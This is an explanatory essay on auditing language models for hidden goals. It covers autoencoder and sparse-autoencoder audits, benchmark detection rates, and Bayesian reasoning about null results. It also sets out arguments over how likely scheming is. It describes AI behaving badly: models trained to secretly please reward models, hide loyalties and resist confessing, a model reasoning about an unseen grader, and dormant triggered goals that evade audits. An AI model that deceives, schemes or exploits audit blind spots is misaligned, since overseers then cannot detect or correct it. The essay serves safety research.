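A newer method doesn't need an earlier model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces

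‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original list of activations, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be attending to in a text. After this step, the two copies together explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations, and the later training raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

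Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on the Claude 3.5 Haiku variant that secretly pleased reward models. The synthetic documents had attributed the reward-model errors to a fictional Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named this study, although its training text contained none of those documents. The paper reports that an automated auditor with this tool and no access to training data identified the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text didn't help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model errors in general.

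This is better evidence than the original exercise provided that a tool can find a motive without finding its source. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study, and it may have added some of that knowledge to what it read from the activations. The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual quirks.

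The descriptions also contain made-up details. In one, the verbalizer quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", and this rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they could not check a claim about what the model wants in the same way.

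Good reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to pick out the right activations while being wrong about what they do, just as a mistaken caption can still pick out the right photograph. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that some descriptions are causally relevant. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, converted both versions back into activations, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

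A persistent goal is also harder for the verbalizer to describe. The reconstructor can learn the average activations and add them to every reconstruction, regardless of the description. If a goal contributes the same vector on every text, that vector is part of the average, so the verbalizer gets almost no reward for mentioning it. The planted motive was easier to describe because it was active mainly in the Assistant's conversations, which were a small part of the training text.

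Auditors now commonly use these tools before companies release new models, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the post-training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the tools' descriptions indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply had mentioned. For base models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report only that their autoencoders "appear to transfer to the pretrained model", which they did not study carefully. They don't describe searching base models for goals.

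In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the method with subtraction. They gave the verbalizer the difference in activations between a model trained to conceal a word and the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. This avoids losing information that stays constant, but it again requires an earlier model.

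### Detection rates on many planted behaviors

A single planted goal can't show how well a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They made 56 models by combining two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

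| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model that varies raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model that has the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

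The best tools in the table work on the model's text, not its activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they did help in some cases. With one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time on these confessions.

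Most of the improvement from continuing raw text came from models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and those models could reproduce similar documents. This makes the result less encouraging for base models, which people also use by having them continue raw text. Among models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessions, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

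Results on other benchmarks also depend on how researchers plant a behavior. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared variants of the same model organisms using four interpretability techniques, and in most cases found a substantial difference between the most and least readable variants. The techniques succeeded much less often than earlier work had suggested. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models. Auditors found biases about race most often and biases about age least often. When they worked without interpretability tools, their success correlated strongly (0.79) with how openly a model stated its bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors also helps with natural ones.

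A method may also report goals that aren't there. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated auditor that read a model's answers without being told whether researchers had planted a goal. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly found no goal in an ordinary Llama-70B only 8 per cent of the time, even with 50 answers to read. It usually reported that the model's goal was to maximise user engagement. With two other prompts, the figures were 49 and 53 per cent. An auditor could have a high detection rate simply because it nearly always reports a goal.

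### Planting a goal in a base model

None of these exercises planted a persistent goal in a base model, and doing so is harder than it sounds. If researchers trained a base model on thousands of stories in which councils build libraries, it would learn that such stories usually end with libraries. An ordinary predictor should learn that base rate even if it has no goal.

A better control would have the base model continue stories about many different mayors and reward it whenever a library got built, while also training it on plenty of ordinary text to avoid an obvious trace. The researchers would then describe a population of writers evenly split between libraries and car parks, and check that the model still leaned towards libraries by the same amount. They would also need a control model with the same training but randomly assigned rewards, to measure false alarms.

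Auditors could then search both models without access to the training data or any earlier version. The researchers could plant goals that shift the log-odds by 2, 1 and 0.5 to find out how weak a goal each method can detect. These goals would still come from training after the main pretraining run, but the researchers could get closer to the natural case by training a small model from scratch and mixing the rewards into pretraining from the start.

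## How far does finding nothing count against a hidden goal?

If trials with planted goals showed how often a method finds a goal that is really there, researchers could work out what to conclude when the same method finds nothing in an ordinary base model. The probability that a method detects a goal when one is present is its sensitivity, s. Researchers also need a prior, p, which is how likely they thought a persistent goal was before they looked. If the method never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has a goal even though the search found nothing:

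P(goal | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that the model has a goal and the method misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the model has no goal.

All the probabilities here are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or s for natural goals in base models. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 base models have a persistent goal, so p is 5 per cent. A method with a sensitivity of 0.8 would find 40 of the 50 goals and miss 10. It would find nothing in 960 models, including those 10, so the probability of a goal in any one of the 960 would be 1.0 per cent. A method with a sensitivity of 0.2 would miss 40 goals and find nothing in 990 models, so finding nothing would lower the probability only from 5 per cent to 4.0 per cent.

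False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. If the better method also gave false alarms on half of the 950 models without a goal, only 475 of them would pass. The 10 models with missed goals would then make up 2.1 per cent of the 485 that passed.

### Searches that share a blind spot

Suppose three methods each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and none of them finds anything. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a real goal is 0.5³, or 0.125, and the probability of a goal falls from 5 to 0.65 per cent. If all three miss exactly the same goals, the probability falls only to 2.6 per cent, the same as after one search.

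Interpretability methods probably share blind spots. Probes, differences in average activations and sparse autoencoders all tend to miss a component that stays the same on every prompt. Steering experiments usually start from a direction that one of these methods found, so they won't reveal a goal that the method missed.

Partial overlap is more realistic than either extreme. Suppose a quarter of possible goals are invisible to all three methods, and each method independently finds two-thirds of the rest. Each method still has a sensitivity of 0.5, but the chance that all three miss a goal is 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/3)³, or about 0.28. If all three find nothing, the probability of a goal is therefore 1.4 per cent. A hundred more null results from methods with the same blind spot couldn't bring it below 1.3 per cent, but a single null result from a new method able to detect half of the invisible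 goals, and no others, would bring it down to 0.8 per cent.

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, recommends combining different kinds of evidence. He thinks interpretability can add a "de-correlated signal" to tests of what a model writes. For example, if a feature dictionary had absorbed a constant preference for libraries into its bias term, a coin-toss test might still reveal that preference. But a goal that is inactive during testing may show up in neither the output nor the activations.

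### Looking for the wrong thing

Sensitivity depends on the goal as well as the method. The measured detection rates come from goals that researchers planted themselves, mostly in post-trained models, and a goal that arose in pretraining could be much harder to find.

One reason a search could miss a hidden goal is that nobody knows what format it would have. NicholasKees and janus use an example from chess to show how unfamiliar a network's internal units might be. Master players remember positions well because they treat common arrangements of pieces, such as a group of pawns, as single units. Their advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network might similarly compress its plans into units that a researcher wouldn't think to look for. NicholasKees and janus add that the more a network compresses a representation, the harder it is to tell from noise.

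They also warn that researchers often test something narrower than the hypothesis they care about. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network proposes candidate solutions, but an experiment with linear probes tests only whether it proposes them in a format that linear probes can read. Researchers can't conclude much about the original hypothesis from a negative result, because the network may be proposing solutions in another way.

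When a method can detect only one kind of goal, finding nothing can be strong evidence against that kind but much weaker evidence against goals in general. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of having a persistent goal, and 30 per cent of possible goals take the form of a direction that varies between prompts. A method finds 80 per cent of those and none of the others, so its sensitivity to persistent goals in general is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. If it finds nothing, the probability of a goal in the tested format falls from 1.5 to 0.3 per cent, but the probability of a goal in any format falls only from 5 to 3.8 per cent. A paper that reported only the first result, even accurately, could leave readers badly mistaken about the second.

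NicholasKees and janus suggest collecting many observations at once instead of designing experiments that each give a single yes or no. Researchers would have less need to guess the format in advance, but they would still have to recognise a goal among everything they recorded.

### How researchers rate their tools

Nanda argues that proving something is absent from a network is very hard, because researchers can't easily know that they didn't just miss it. He asks how much of the model they would need to understand, and whether 99 per cent would be enough. He was writing about deception in advanced AI, but the same difficulty applies to base models. Partly for this reason, by 2025 he thought that neither interpretability nor testing a model's output was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for AI systems far more intelligent than people, unless there was a major breakthrough. He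 had previously believed that interpretability was a realistic path to such safeguards, and perhaps the only one.

In a footnote, Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. For one search that finds nothing to reduce the probability of a hidden goal from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its sensitivity would have to be about 0.98. When a commenter pointed to probes that had detected deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models, though he thought they might in a well-studied domain on a well-studied model. Natural goals in base models are not well studied, and the right answer to a search for one is not known.

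Another commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Someone else replied that the explanations they knew of each covered only a tiny part of a model, and accounted for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of that part.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving particular safety problems. Nanda remains enthusiastic about some simple tools, and told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". But in Robert Wiblin's summary of his view, Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

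*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey also worries that reading models' output will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, a post-trained model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes internal tools more useful, but no better at detecting hidden goals.

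The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood efficacy and limits. Without a good estimate of those limits, nobody can put a trustworthy value of s into Bayes' rule.

Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that the field gave up too early on studying individual neurons, the basic units of a network. In preliminary audits of the post-trained model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. They estimate that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

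If he is right, searches of base models could become much more sensitive. But even 2 per cent of a million neurons is 20,000, and a goal could be spread over neurons that each have an ordinary function. A researcher could read accurate labels for neurons that represent councils, costs and public buildings without noticing that the connections between them made the model favor libraries.

A weak goal could also be in activity that seems unimportant. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of network raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. This makes it easier to explain most of what a network does, but it also means that a goal that slightly shifts a few choices could be anywhere in the large share of activity that has little effect on the loss. The post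 also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether interpretability techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

### Goals that are usually inactive

A goal may be dormant, active only in rare contexts. Suppose a base model favors libraries only when the text makes clear that a real council will act on the model's output. Researchers could give it thousands of stories about mayors, vary every character, and find nothing. Their result would be correct for stories, but it would be almost no evidence about whether the model favors libraries when a council will act on its output.

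Finding nothing in a search of ordinary text should therefore lower the probability of an active goal much more than that of a dormant one. Suppose that, of 1,000 base models, 25 have a goal that is active in ordinary text and 25 have a dormant one. The search finds 20 of the active goals and none of the dormant ones. Of the 980 models in which it finds nothing, 5 have an active goal and 25 have a dormant one. The probability of an active goal has fallen from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent, while that of a dormant goal has risen slightly, from 2.5 to 2.6 per cent.

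Larger samples help, up to a point. A flawless search of 10,000 randomly chosen texts would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching a goal that is active in 3 of every 10,000 texts. If the search found nothing, researchers could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. But at a rate only slightly lower, the goal would still be active in nearly 3,000 texts a day if the model processed ten million. Sampling more texts also wouldn't test a context that never occurs in the researchers' collection, such as a date in the future.

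The mechanism for a dormant goal must still exist in the weights, so researchers could look for it there without finding the trigger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) presents methods of this kind for models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in hidden ways, including some with backdoors (behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger). This is encouraging for triggers added after pretraining, but the methods compare each neuron with its counterpart from before fine-tuning, which a base model doesn't have.

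Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls the training of certain networks can hide behaviors in them that no efficient test will find, so every search method has limits. Hiding behaviors this way requires deliberate construction, however, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary pretraining to do it by accident.

### How likely was a goal to begin with?

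The prior often matters more than the search. The table gives the probability of a goal after one search finds nothing, again assuming no false alarms.

| Sensitivity | Prior of 0.5% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 2.6% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 17% |

Someone who starts out thinking a hidden goal is 50 per cent likely, then sees a fairly sensitive search find nothing, should still be much more worried than someone who starts at 0.5 per cent and hasn't looked. People do disagree this much about hidden goals in AI, mostly because of theoretical arguments.

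The main argument for a low prior is that pretraining penalises any goal that distorts a model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an agent with a goal other than prediction either predicts less well because it is trying to do something else, or predicts well only to survive training.

The mayor stories illustrate how large the penalty might be. Suppose writers are evenly split on whether the clerk builds a library. A model that gives each building a 50 per cent probability has an average loss of 0.693 on that choice. The hidden goal that adds 0.5 to the log-odds raises the loss to 0.724. If a choice like this comes up once in every 100,000 tokens, the goal adds only about 0.0000003 to the average loss per token, too little to notice on a graph.

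But ten trillion tokens of training text would contain 100 million such choices, and the extra loss would total about three million. An ideal learner would abandon the goal given all this evidence. Real training is much noisier, so a small bias might survive, though training would have many chances to correct it. If the goal affected only one choice in every trillion tokens, there would be ten such choices and a total extra loss of about 0.3. The argument from loss is therefore strong evidence against goals that often affect ordinary text, but very weak evidence against dormant ones. Finding nothing in a search of ordinary text is also weak evidence against dormant goals.

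Hubinger and colleagues also argue from simplicity that a deceptive goal is less likely in pretraining than elsewhere. Hubinger had argued earlier that training might favor deceptive models because their goals can be very simple. Satisfying human preferences is a complicated goal, so a model with a simpler aim, which worked out during training what its developers wanted, could take less information to specify. But nearly all the complexity of prediction lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive model also has to do. Once a model can do that, adding the goal of minimising the loss is almost trivial, so a deceptive goal saves little.

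They acknowledge that the goal of prediction could be more complicated than it first appears, because a predictor also needs some idea of which data it is supposed to predict and how that data gets from the world into its training text. It might have to extend this idea to situations that never came up in training, such as a world with no people left to collect the data. The argument also only compares prediction with other goals, so it doesn't show that a predictor would have no goal at all.

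A common opposing argument is a counting argument. In the general form that *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For base models, the argument would be that countless hidden goals are compatible with good predictions, while having no hidden goal is only one possibility. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith used a counting argument in a report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later.

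Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond that by the same reasoning we should expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that get those 992 right do badly on the rest, yet trained networks still generalise.

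Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained classifiers to do almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks often had weights close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. The number of possible outcomes is therefore a poor guide to which one training will reach.

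Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" version of his argument more convincing. In this version, a model seems able to become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we can explain why training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope think this fails for the same reason as the strict version. Some readers agreed that the strict version was weak, because it treats every goal as equally likely. Others objected that networks avoid overfitting partly because engineers spent years learning how to prevent it, and nobody has yet had the chance to do the same for scheming.

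The comparison with overfitting is also limited because a network with a dormant goal would pass the test that detects overfitting. Researchers test networks on new examples and discard those that fail. The success of neural networks on new data is therefore good evidence that training doesn't usually choose at random among all the functions that fit the training data, but it is weaker evidence about behavior in contexts that no test includes. Belrose and Pope offer a reason to doubt dormant goals in particular. Trained networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. This tendency has exceptions, since researchers can train backdoors into models.

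They also doubt that training would give a network a separate component that could hold any goal while the rest of the network worked out how to achieve it. Such a general component would be inefficient, because the network would have to store information relevant to many goals it never pursues. They think a network is more likely to learn a collection of context-dependent habits, which people may or may not choose to describe as a goal. If they are right, researchers who look for a goal component should expect to find nothing, even in a model whose habits together amount to a consistent preference. That lowers the prior probability of a goal stored in a separate component, but it also makes the search less likely to detect such a preference.

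Hubinger and colleagues think a competent predictor would be a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity", because it has to decide how to use its limited computation. To predict what will appear on an internet forum tomorrow, it can't model the whole world, so it must work out which parts are relevant. This argument makes internal objectives more likely, but the objective in this example is to spend computation where it improves the prediction. It would become a worrying persistent goal only if it began to influence what the model writes, for example by moving stories into small rooms with few people because those take less computation to model. Such a bias would raise the loss on ordinary text.

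Belrose and Pope argue that even a real internal objective might not produce anything like scheming. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The classifier's objective only adjusts the language model's existing tendencies. If the system considered an enormous number of plans, it would probably choose ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating, and would be unlikely to blackmail the hospital. This is a good reason to doubt that every internal objective leads to scheming. But the hidden goal in the mayor stories also only adjusts existing tendencies, by 0.5 in log-odds, and it still counts as a persistent goal.

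Pretraining adjusts weights according to their effect on predictions, so it neither penalizes a dormant goal that never affects a prediction nor helps one form. Such a goal would have to arise as a by-product of something useful, and nobody has given a convincing account of how pretraining would produce a whole goal that way.

A deceptive model that predicts well in order to survive training avoids this difficulty, because its goal contributes to its predictions. But Hubinger and colleagues describe such a model as planning for its real aim and concluding that it should predict text. If it plans this way whenever it reads a document, the goal is active in the network even on ordinary text, although the output looks like an honest predictor's. A sufficiently sensitive search of the activations could then find the goal without any rare trigger.
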